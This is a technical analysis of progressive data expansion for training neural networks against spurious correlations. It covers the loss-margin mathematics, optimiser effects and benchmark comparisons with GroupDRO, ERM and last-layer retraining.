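The second explanation concerns the weights. If the network already classifies new examples confidently by the core feature, their loss weights are small, and they contribute little to any gradient. The two-margin loss in *Complexity Matters* expresses this in terms of the core margin $\gamma_c$ and the spurious margin $\gamma_s$:

$$L(\gamma_c,\gamma_s) = \alpha\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)}\big).$$

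The first term is the loss on the aligned examples and the second the loss on the conflicting ones. Differentiating with respect to $\gamma_s$ and setting $\gamma_s = 0$ gives the push towards a spurious feature that the network does not yet use:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma_s}\bigg|_{\gamma_s=0} = (2\alpha-1)\,\text{sigmoid}(-\gamma_c).$$

The first factor is the imbalance in the data, and the second is the loss weight that all examples share. The table gives this push at $\alpha = 0.95$. It also gives the spurious margin that minimises the loss if the core margin stays fixed, and a conflicting example's output in favour of its label at that spurious margin.

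| Core margin | Push towards the spurious feature | Spurious margin that minimises the loss | Output on a conflicting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 2.94 | −2.94 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 2.17 | −1.17 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 1.57 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 1.49 | 3.51 |

A core margin of 3 reduces the push to less than a tenth of its initial value. If the margin stayed at 3, a spurious alignment in the cubic network would take about 10.5 times as long to start growing rapidly.

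The core feature's growth coefficient falls by the same factor, so the ratio between the two coefficients does not change. But the core alignment is already much larger when the remaining data are added, and each alignment grows at a rate proportional to its own square. If the core feature has a strength of 0.2, a single neuron that supplies a core margin of 3 has a core alignment of 7.2. Even on the full synthetic data, this alignment grows about five times as fast as a spurious alignment of 0.3.

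That advantage may not last. The spurious coefficient is 120 times larger on the full data, while the core alignment in this example is only 24 times larger, so the spurious alignment would eventually catch up if the loss weights stayed high. The falling loss weights delay this.

### The same effect in reverse

Ordinary training produces the opposite case, in which the core gradient falls to $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times its initial value once the spurious margin settles, or 19% at $\alpha = 0.95$. The core gradient doesn't vanish because the spurious feature predicts the wrong label on conflicting examples, which keeps their loss weights high. The core feature predicts the right label on every example, so a growing core margin can reduce the spurious gradient toward zero. At a core margin of 5, the spurious gradient is about 1.3% of its initial value.

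For the idealised neuron of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the time that the core weight needs to overtake a settled spurious weight is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{R}\log\frac{\sqrt{\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}}{w_0},$$

where $R$ is the growth rate of the core weight (0.28 at $\alpha = 0.95$), $w_0$ is its starting value and $\tau$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. For $w_0 = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives about 370 steps at $\alpha = 0.95$ and about 1,180 at $\alpha = 0.99$. A starting weight ten times larger would save about 165 steps in the first case. A head start on the core feature therefore helps in this model too, but only through its logarithm, because the core weight grows in proportion to itself rather than to its square.

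### The full data still favour the spurious feature

A large core margin weakens the push towards the spurious feature but does not reverse it. As the table shows, the loss-minimising spurious margin at $\alpha=0.95$ is positive for every core margin, falling from 2.94 at $\gamma_c = 0$ towards 1.47 as the core margin grows.

*Complexity Matters* gives a different limit. It places the optimum at $\gamma_c \to \infty$ and states that $\gamma_s \to 0$ there. The paper's own loss function does not support this. When the core margin is large, the loss is approximately

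$$e^{-\gamma_c}\big[\alpha\, e^{-\gamma_s} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{\gamma_s}\big].$$

The core margin appears only in the factor outside the bracket, so it does not affect the minimizing $\gamma_s$, which is $\tfrac12\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, or 1.47 for $\alpha = 0.95$.

The benefit of using the spurious feature shrinks toward zero as the core margin grows. Changing the spurious margin from 0 to its best value lowers the loss by about 0.49 when the core margin is 0, but by less than 0.004 when the core margin is 5. The spurious margin also becomes small relative to the core margin, which keeps growing.

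*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* supports this reading with a separate analysis. It proves that, for linear classifiers trained on the exponential loss, the ratio of spurious to core output falls at least as fast as $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} / \log t$, where $t$ is the training time. In its simplest example, the ratio falls to zero because the core output keeps growing, though the network keeps using the spurious feature.

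One can solve the same linear model for a network that starts on the unbalanced data after a warm-up. If both features have strength 1, the core margin starts at $C$ and the spurious margin at zero, then after time $t$

$$\gamma_s(t) = \tfrac12\Big[\log\big(e^{C}+2\alpha t\big) - \log\big(e^{C}+2(1-\alpha)t\big)\Big].$$

The next table compares a start from $C = 0$ with a start from $C = 3$ at $\alpha = 0.95$.

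| Training time on unbalanced data | Spurious margin without a warm-up | Spurious margin after a warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 1.39 |
| Limit | 1.47 | 1.47 |

The warm-up delays learning of the spurious feature but does not change the margin that feature eventually reaches. Long training on the full data would undo part of the benefit of the balanced subset, which is a reason to choose PDE's final network by validation accuracy rather than keep the last one.

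Accuracy can survive even if the spurious margin reaches its resting value, provided that the core margin is larger. Setting the two margins equal at the resting point gives the smallest core margin that still classifies conflicting examples correctly:

$$\gamma_c > \tfrac12\log\frac{3\alpha-1}{1-\alpha}.$$

For a balanced set of 400 examples plus $k$ aligned ones, the right-hand side simplifies to $\tfrac12\log(1+k/100)$. The following values omit the noise patch, which would raise the requirement.

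| Aligned examples added to 400 | Aligned share | Core margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.5% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 60% | 0.35 |
| 400 | 75% | 0.80 |
| 1,600 | 90% | 1.42 |
| 9,600 | 98% | 2.29 |

Four extra examples restore the condition under which a network starting from small weights learns the spurious feature first, but a network that already has even a slight core margin can train on them without coming to rely on that feature. The core margin needed rises slowly as examples are added, so adding the data gradually lets the margin grow before a larger one is needed.

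### Why the size of a portion matters

So far, every example has had the same core margin. But after a warm-up on a few hundred pictures, the network may be much more confident on those pictures than on new ones, partly because it has memorised some of them. The old pictures then have very small loss weights, so they can no longer counteract the gradient from the new ones.

Suppose that all 224 pictures in the Waterbirds subset have a core margin (the output in favour of the label before the background contributes) of 5, and that ten new aligned pictures have a core margin of only 1. The gradients along the spurious feature then balance at a spurious margin of about 0.8. If the new pictures also had a core margin of 5, the spurious margin would settle at 0.04. With 100 new aligned pictures at a core margin of 1, it would settle at about 1.95. A new conflicting picture with a core margin of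 1 would still be classified correctly after the ten pictures were added, but not after the 100.

These are resting values for fixed core margins, but in practice the network also learns the new birds. Pausing between portions helps because once the network has fitted the new pictures, their loss weights fall and the next portion starts from a higher core margin. Deng and colleagues add 10 pictures at a time on Waterbirds (4.5% of the warm-up set), 50 on CelebA (0.9%) and 300 comments on CivilComments (2.2%).

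The calculation also implies that a longer warm-up is not always safer. If the network only memorises the small subset during the extra passes, this lowers the loss weights of the subset's conflicting pictures without raising the core margin on new ones.

### Learned spurious features persist

A spurious feature that the network learns during an early portion may be hard to remove later. In the *Complexity Matters* experiments with a high aligned share, the neurons that had learned the spurious feature kept large weights in both layers, even when the loss included a penalty on weights.

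The paper offers two reasons. First, as long as the core margin is finite, the loss is lower with a positive spurious margin, so minimising it does not remove the spurious feature entirely. Second, under a condition on the weights of an idealised network, a neuron that has specialised in the spurious feature receives no gradient on its core inputs, so it cannot switch to the core feature. In a small network, such neurons may leave too few others to learn the core feature.

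This persistence favours learning the core feature first, but it doesn't guarantee that learning in this order will protect the core feature's neurons in the same way. In the cubic patch network, a neuron's gradient along $v_s$ depends on its core alignment only through the loss weights, so a neuron that has learned the core feature can still learn the spurious one.

### Removing momentum and gradual expansion

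Deng and colleagues tested the two components of the expansion separately on the synthetic data. They cleared the stored gradients after the warm-up, added all the remaining data at once, or did both. Worst-group accuracy was as follows.

| | Momentum kept | Momentum reset |
|---|---|---|
| Data added in small portions | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| All data added at once | 74.2% | 67.7% |

Ordinary training on the same data scored 0%. The network in the bottom right cell scored 67.7% with neither stored gradients nor a gradual expansion, so the improvement must come from the weights it learned in the warm-up. This is the clearest evidence for the second explanation, although the experiment does not measure the core margin.

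Gradual expansion accounts for most of the rest. It raised accuracy by 18.8 points when momentum was kept and by 24.8 points when momentum was reset. With gradual expansion, keeping momentum added only 0.5 points, far less than expected if stored gradients were the main protection.

Keeping the momentum mattered more when all the remaining data were added at once, with a gain of 6.5 points. Momentum's short memory can explain this difference. When thousands of aligned examples are added together, the spurious feature may start growing rapidly within a few dozen steps, while the stored gradients are still strengthening updates along the core feature. When the data are added gradually, the stored gradients fade while the imbalance is still tiny.

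The full method's accuracy also suggests that the final network hardly used the spurious feature. An early version of the results gave 94.32% for the worst group and 93.04% overall. These figures cannot both be right, because the worst group's accuracy cannot exceed the average, but they differ by only 1.28 points, compared with almost 98 points for ordinary training. If the spurious margin had been near its resting value for the full data, accuracy would have differed much more between aligned and conflicting examples.

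### The optimiser reset on Waterbirds

On photographs, resetting the optimiser had a much larger effect. When Deng and colleagues cleared its stored gradients after the warm-up on Waterbirds, accuracy fell quickly during the expansion. They conclude that the stored gradients had been keeping the network from quickly learning the background.

Losing the stored gradients should not by itself speed up the learning of the background, so this result supports the momentum explanation less than it first appears to. After a reset, the running average starts again from zero. With a coefficient of 0.9, the first step is only about a tenth as long as it would be after many steps with the same gradient, so the reset initially slows the learning of both the spurious feature and the core one.

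The learning rate may be responsible instead. Deng and colleagues' published command for running PDE on Waterbirds includes a schedule that multiplies the learning rate by 0.01. If this reduction takes effect when the expansion begins, the 40 steps between one added portion of data and the next move the network about as far as 0.4 steps at the original rate, given the same gradients. The network then has little opportunity to learn to rely on the background, whatever gradients the optimiser has stored. If resetting the optimiser also restored the original rate, the network would have taken steps a hundred times longer than in the run without a reset. Clearing the stored gradients without changing the learning rate would separate the two effects.

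A lower learning rate also reduces the random fluctuations between batches, which could account for some of the 4.3 points that worst-group accuracy gained on Waterbirds after the warm-up. The lower rate is unlikely to explain the benefit of the expansion in general, because worst-group accuracy also rose by 3.2 points on CelebA and 3.8 points on CivilComments, and the commands for those datasets don't lower the learning rate.

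## What the benchmark experiments show

In Deng and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, PDE had higher worst-group accuracy than their own runs of ordinary training and GroupDRO. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the warm-up on balanced data, and the networks they selected had trained on very little of the remaining data. The results are therefore better evidence for training on balanced data than for gradually adding the rest.

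The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the comments. For every method, including PDE, they chose the final network by its worst-group accuracy on the validation set and then evaluated it on the test set. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of an identity and a label.

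### PDE and its competitors

GroupDRO, the main competitor, tries to make the largest group loss as small as possible:

$$\min_W\; \max_g\; L_g(W),$$

where $L_g(W)$ is the average loss on group $g$. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, describe how the training works. Each group has a weight, which the method multiplies at every update by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's current loss. It then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. A group that the network still gets wrong can therefore supply most of the gradient, however few examples it has.

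Last-layer retraining reverses the order of PDE. It first trains the whole network on the unbalanced data, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on group-balanced data. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Elastic Representation* that this can work because ordinary training often learns the core feature, but the last layer gives too much weight to the spurious one.

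The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. Deng and colleagues took the figures for last-layer retraining from earlier work and produced the others themselves.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0 (97.1) | 45.0 (94.8) | 58.2 (92.2) |
| Balanced subset alone | 86.9 (89.2) | 86.1 (91.3) | 64.7 (83.7) |
| GroupDRO | 86.7 (93.2) | 86.3 (92.9) | 69.4 (89.6) |
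| Last-layer retraining, training data | 90.2 (97.0) | 80.7 (90.6) | 58.0 (92.0) |
| Last-layer retraining, validation data | 92.9 (94.2) | 88.3 (91.3) | 70.1 (87.2) |
| PDE | 90.3 (92.4) | 91.0 (92.0) | 71.5 (86.3) |

PDE leads GroupDRO by 3.6 points on Waterbirds, 4.7 on CelebA and 2.1 on CivilComments. On average it is only 0.5 points ahead of last-layer retraining with validation data, which does better on Waterbirds. That method has an advantage there because the validation set has balanced backgrounds, and it can train on pictures whose background conflicts with the bird, which the other methods use only to choose a network. With training data alone, last-layer retraining matches PDE on Waterbirds, is ten points behind it on CelebA and does no better than ERM on CivilComments.

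PDE gives up some average accuracy for these gains. Compared with ERM, it drops 4.7 points on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA and 5.9 on CivilComments. Some drop is to be expected on Waterbirds, where a network that uses only the background already averages 95%. Compared with GroupDRO, the drop is less than a point on the image datasets but 3.3 points on CivilComments.

The CivilComments comparison also uses different groups for the two methods. Researchers usually give GroupDRO four groups because it has to compute a loss for every group in every batch, while PDE's subset drew on all 512. Part of PDE's lead may come from this finer grouping rather than from the order of training.

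### Accuracy after each stage

Deng and colleagues also measured accuracy at the end of the warm-up. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of PDE's total gain over ERM that the network had made by then.

| Dataset | Worst group after warm-up | Worst group after expansion | Average, before and after expansion | Share of gain from warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 90.3% | 91.9% → 92.4% | 79% |
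| CelebA | 87.8% | 91.0% | 92.1% → 92.0% | 93% |
| CivilComments | 67.7% | 71.5% | 78.8% → 86.3% | 71% |

The warm-up figures are close to those for training on the subset alone, as expected. The largest difference is on CivilComments, where the subset-alone result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 7.8 points).

### How much unbalanced data the selected networks had seen

PDE is meant to keep adding data until the network has trained on all of it. Deng and colleagues do not state how much of the data the selected networks had trained on, but readers can work it out from the reported training times. These are measured in passes over the full training set, so one pass over Waterbirds means 4,795 pictures even when the network is training on a smaller set.

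On Waterbirds, the selected network came after an average of 8.9 passes, or about 42,700 pictures, counting repeats. The warm-up used 31,360 of these, leaving about 11,300 for the expansion. The first portion of ten new pictures brings the training set to 234 pictures, so ten epochs use 2,340. The next three portions use 2,440, 2,540 and 2,640, which brings the total for the four portions to 9,960. On average, the selected network therefore came about halfway through training with the fifth portion. The same calculation for the other datasets gives the following results.

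| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes until the selected network | 8.9 ± 1.8 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 2.1 ± 1.1 |
| Passes used by the warm-up | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Latest portion added | 5th | 1st | 12th |
| Examples added so far | 50 | 50 | 3,600 |
| Share of the remaining data | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

The number of portions the selected network had received varies widely between runs, but not enough to change the conclusion. Within one standard deviation of the mean, it ranges from two to eight on Waterbirds and from three to twenty on CivilComments. On CelebA, the range extends from a network selected before the warm-up ended to one that had received two portions, or 100 of more than 157,000 pictures.

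The commands that Deng and colleagues released with their code specify the same warm-up lengths, intervals and portion sizes. The CivilComments command also ends training after 108 epochs, when the network has received about 14,000 of the 255,000 remaining comments, so even the final network has not trained on the full dataset. At the published pace, adding all of Waterbirds would take about 2,400 passes over the full training set, and adding all of CelebA would take about 16,000.

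The benchmark results therefore do not test whether a network can tolerate the full unbalanced data after a warm-up. If each portion of Waterbirds contains similar numbers from the three groups that still have pictures, the aligned share at the stopping point is about 53%. At that share, the spurious margin of a network that had not learned the birds would settle at 0.12, compared with 2.9 on the full data. On CelebA, adding fifty pictures changes each group's share of the set by less than one percentage point. The evidence that a network can tolerate the full data comes from the synthetic data, where a network that received all the remaining examples at once after the warm-up still reached 74.2% on the worst group.

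Because training stopped early, the published accuracies come from networks trained on nearly balanced data. The early stopping does not prove that more data would have done harm, because worst-group accuracy on the validation set may have levelled off rather than fallen.

### Where the gain after the warm-up came from

On CelebA, the fifty new pictures made up less than 1% of the training set, so they are unlikely to have caused the 3.2-point gain. Further training on the balanced pictures, or the choice of the best epoch, is a more plausible explanation.

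On Waterbirds, the lower learning rate seems to matter most. For the main result, Deng and colleagues cut it from 0.01 to 0.0001 after the warm-up. When they left it at 0.01, worst-group accuracy was 85.4%, no better than at the end of the warm-up. Cuts to 0.001 and 0.00001 gave 89.4% and 89.5%. (Adding 50 pictures at a time instead of ten, at the rate of 0.0001, gave 88.1%.)

The selected network took only about 200 steps after the warm-up. At the reduced learning rate, those amount to about two warm-up steps, so the network can't have learned much from the new bird pictures. Lowering the learning rate without adding pictures would show how much of the 4.3-point gain depends on the added pictures.

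New data probably helped more on CivilComments. The 3,600 added comments enlarged the subset by a quarter, and average accuracy rose by 7.5 points, twice the gain in worst-group accuracy.

### Training cost

GroupDRO needed 92 passes over Waterbirds to reach its best network, about ten times as many as PDE. On CelebA, GroupDRO needed 23.7 passes and PDE needed 0.7, a factor of 34. On CivilComments, GroupDRO needed 3.3 passes and PDE needed 2.1.

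Most of the difference between PDE and GroupDRO on the image datasets comes from the learning rate, which was a thousand times higher for PDE. GroupDRO did much worse on Waterbirds when it used PDE's faster settings. On CivilComments, where both methods used the same learning rate and weight decay, PDE's advantage is smaller than the variation between runs.

PDE also takes little compute because the selected networks come early in the expansion. The figures leave out any training after the best epoch and the search for good settings. Deng and colleagues list as a limitation that PDE adds three settings to that search: the length of the warm-up, the number of expansions and the size of each portion. Last-layer retraining, by contrast, needs a complete run of ordinary training first.

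### Later runs of PDE

Several later papers compare against PDE, but many of the numbers are copied. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* lists exactly the 2023 accuracies for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, so its table does not independently confirm them. New runs mainly cover modified methods and other datasets.

Wen and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiments. They used the published code and settings but added a penalty on the activations that feed the last layer, and they measured worst-group accuracy. One part of the penalty favours activations that vary in only a few directions, which should remove some spurious features. The other part limits the overall size of the activations, which keeps the first part from discarding useful features that are correlated with each other.

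| Method with the penalty | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced subset alone | 88.7% | 89.6% | 70.8% |
| GroupDRO | 88.8% | 91.4% | 70.5% |
| PDE | 90.4% | 91.4% | 71.7% |

The PDE figures are within half a point of the originals, which suggests that the published code produces the published accuracy. But the penalty raised the results of training on the subset alone much more, so PDE's lead shrank from 3.4 to 1.7 points on Waterbirds, from 4.9 to 1.8 on CelebA and from 6.8 to 0.9 on CivilComments. Better regularisation of the first stage can apparently provide much of the gain that the second stage adds.

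PDE did worse on datasets for which Deng and colleagues had not tuned it. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tested it on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the objects around them are the spurious feature. PDE's worst-group accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 82.6% for ERM and 85.6% for GroupDRO. ERM already does fairly well on the worst group, so the balanced subset has little bias to remove, and starting with less data may reduce accuracy more than balancing improves it.

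On MultiNLI, PDE reached 65.8% accuracy on the worst group, against 66.8% for ERM and 76.0% for GroupDRO. Its average accuracy was 69.1%, almost 12 points below ERM's. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 3 points, compared with 14 for ERM, but mainly because PDE was less accurate on the other groups. Too short a warm-up or too small a subset could produce this result.

The table gives the same paper's worst-group accuracy on a coloured-digit dataset at different correlation strengths. The second column is the size of an exactly balanced subset, calculated by assuming that the correlation level is the share of aligned examples and that this share is the same in every class.

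| Correlation level | Size of balanced subset | ERM | GroupDRO | PDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% of the data | 30.9% | 73.1% | 72.9% |
| 90% | 20% | 7.8% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| 95% | 10% | 10.1% | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| 99% | 2% | 8.5% | 38.7% | 47.5% |

PDE's accuracy barely changes as the subset shrinks to a quarter of its original size, as one would expect if balance matters more than quantity. Accuracy falls by more than 20 points when only 2% of the data are left. PDE still does better than GroupDRO at that level, though its accuracy varies by about nine points between runs.

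In a harsher test, one of the four groups was absent from the training data. PDE's worst-group accuracy was 8.3%, about the same as ERM's 9.7%, while GroupDRO reached 44.1%. No subset can balance four groups if one is empty. If the subset drew equally from the other three, two thirds of its examples would be aligned, so the spurious gradients would not cancel.

### When the smallest group changes

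A balanced subset gives the smallest group a quarter of the weight, so the network depends heavily on what those few examples look like. Jo and colleagues tested this by changing the smallest group between training and testing. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. On CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training but did in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs.

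| Method | Changed Waterbirds | Changed CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 91.7 ± 0.3% | 59.8 ± 3.2% |
| Last-layer retraining, training data | 89.2 ± 1.5% | 50.3 ± 3.5% |
| PDE | 84.4 ± 4.6% | 56.3 ± 11.2% |

All three methods fail on many of the blond men with glasses, and PDE's accuracy is almost 35 points below its published result on the usual split. PDE also varies more between runs than the other two. Balancing the groups makes the background uninformative, but it does not add kinds of birds or faces that are missing from the training data.

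GroupDRO scores high on the changed Waterbirds because the changed split leaves three mislabelled species out of the smallest test group. These species are labelled as waterbirds but are really landbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels in the original dataset, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. The labelling errors had therefore lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points, which is about the size of PDE's published lead over GroupDRO.

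### How far the baselines vary

The size of PDE's lead over GroupDRO depends on which paper's GroupDRO figures you use. The table compares worst-group accuracies from several papers, some of which copied their figures from earlier work. One of these papers is *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), which studies methods that give each training example its own weight.

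| Source of the GroupDRO figures | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 86.7% | 86.3% | 69.4% |
| Li and colleagues | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.6% | 89.3% | – |
| *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% |

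On Waterbirds, figures for the same method differ by almost 13 points. PDE's 90.3% is well above the lowest and slightly below the highest. On CelebA and CivilComments, PDE beats every figure in the table, but its smallest leads are 1.7 and 0.9 points, respectively. *ProME* (2026), which proposes another method for the same benchmarks, warns that its table of baselines contains reported results rather than controlled comparisons. The same caution applies to rankings of PDE compiled from different papers.

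### Starting from balanced synthetic pictures

*Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) describes a related method called FFR. An image generator produces a balanced set of pictures, and the network trains on these before it trains on the real dataset. The smallest real group therefore doesn't limit the size of the first set. But someone has to know the spurious feature in advance to write suitable prompts, and Yazdan Parast and colleagues point out that poor prompts can produce pictures that make the problem worse.

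FFR would be a harder test of whether the effect of early balanced training lasts, because its second stage trains on the real data rather than a few small portions of it.

### Pretraining, tuning and augmentation

Comparing training on the balanced subset with ordinary training (ERM) is the most direct test of the cancellation argument. Comparing PDE with GroupDRO is little help in explaining why balance works, because GroupDRO also counteracts the imbalance between groups. Training on the subset alone raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 41.1 on CelebA, although it used less than 5% of the data. Differences in tuning are unlikely to explain gains this large. On CivilComments the gain was 6.5 points, less than the standard deviation between runs.

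The networks were pretrained, which breaks the lemma's premise of small random weights and makes it harder to say what caused these gains. Last-layer retraining reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds using the same training pictures, after the network had trained on the unbalanced data. On that dataset, a pretrained network can therefore learn to use the background and still classify birds well once its last layer is corrected, so high worst-group accuracy does not require the spurious gradient to have been zero at the start. One could test the cancellation by training a network from random weights on a balanced subset and measuring during the warm-up how much its output changes when only the background changes.

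Tuning affects the smaller differences between methods. Choosing the best epoch can end training before the network memorises the subset or starts to rely on the background. This helps every method, but the selected network's accuracy does not show whether balanced gradients or early stopping protected it.

Data augmentation, which shows the network randomly altered versions of each picture, accounts for part of PDE's lead on Waterbirds. Without it, Deng and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for PDE and 86.7% for GroupDRO. Augmentation raised PDE to 90.3% but lowered GroupDRO to 85.7%, so their main comparison uses it only for PDE. PDE leads by 3.6 points in that comparison and by 2.2 when neither method uses augmentation. Augmentation does not change the group proportions, but it makes the 224 pictures in the balanced subset harder to memorise. It raised PDE's average accuracy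 by 2.9 points, about twice the gain in worst-group accuracy.
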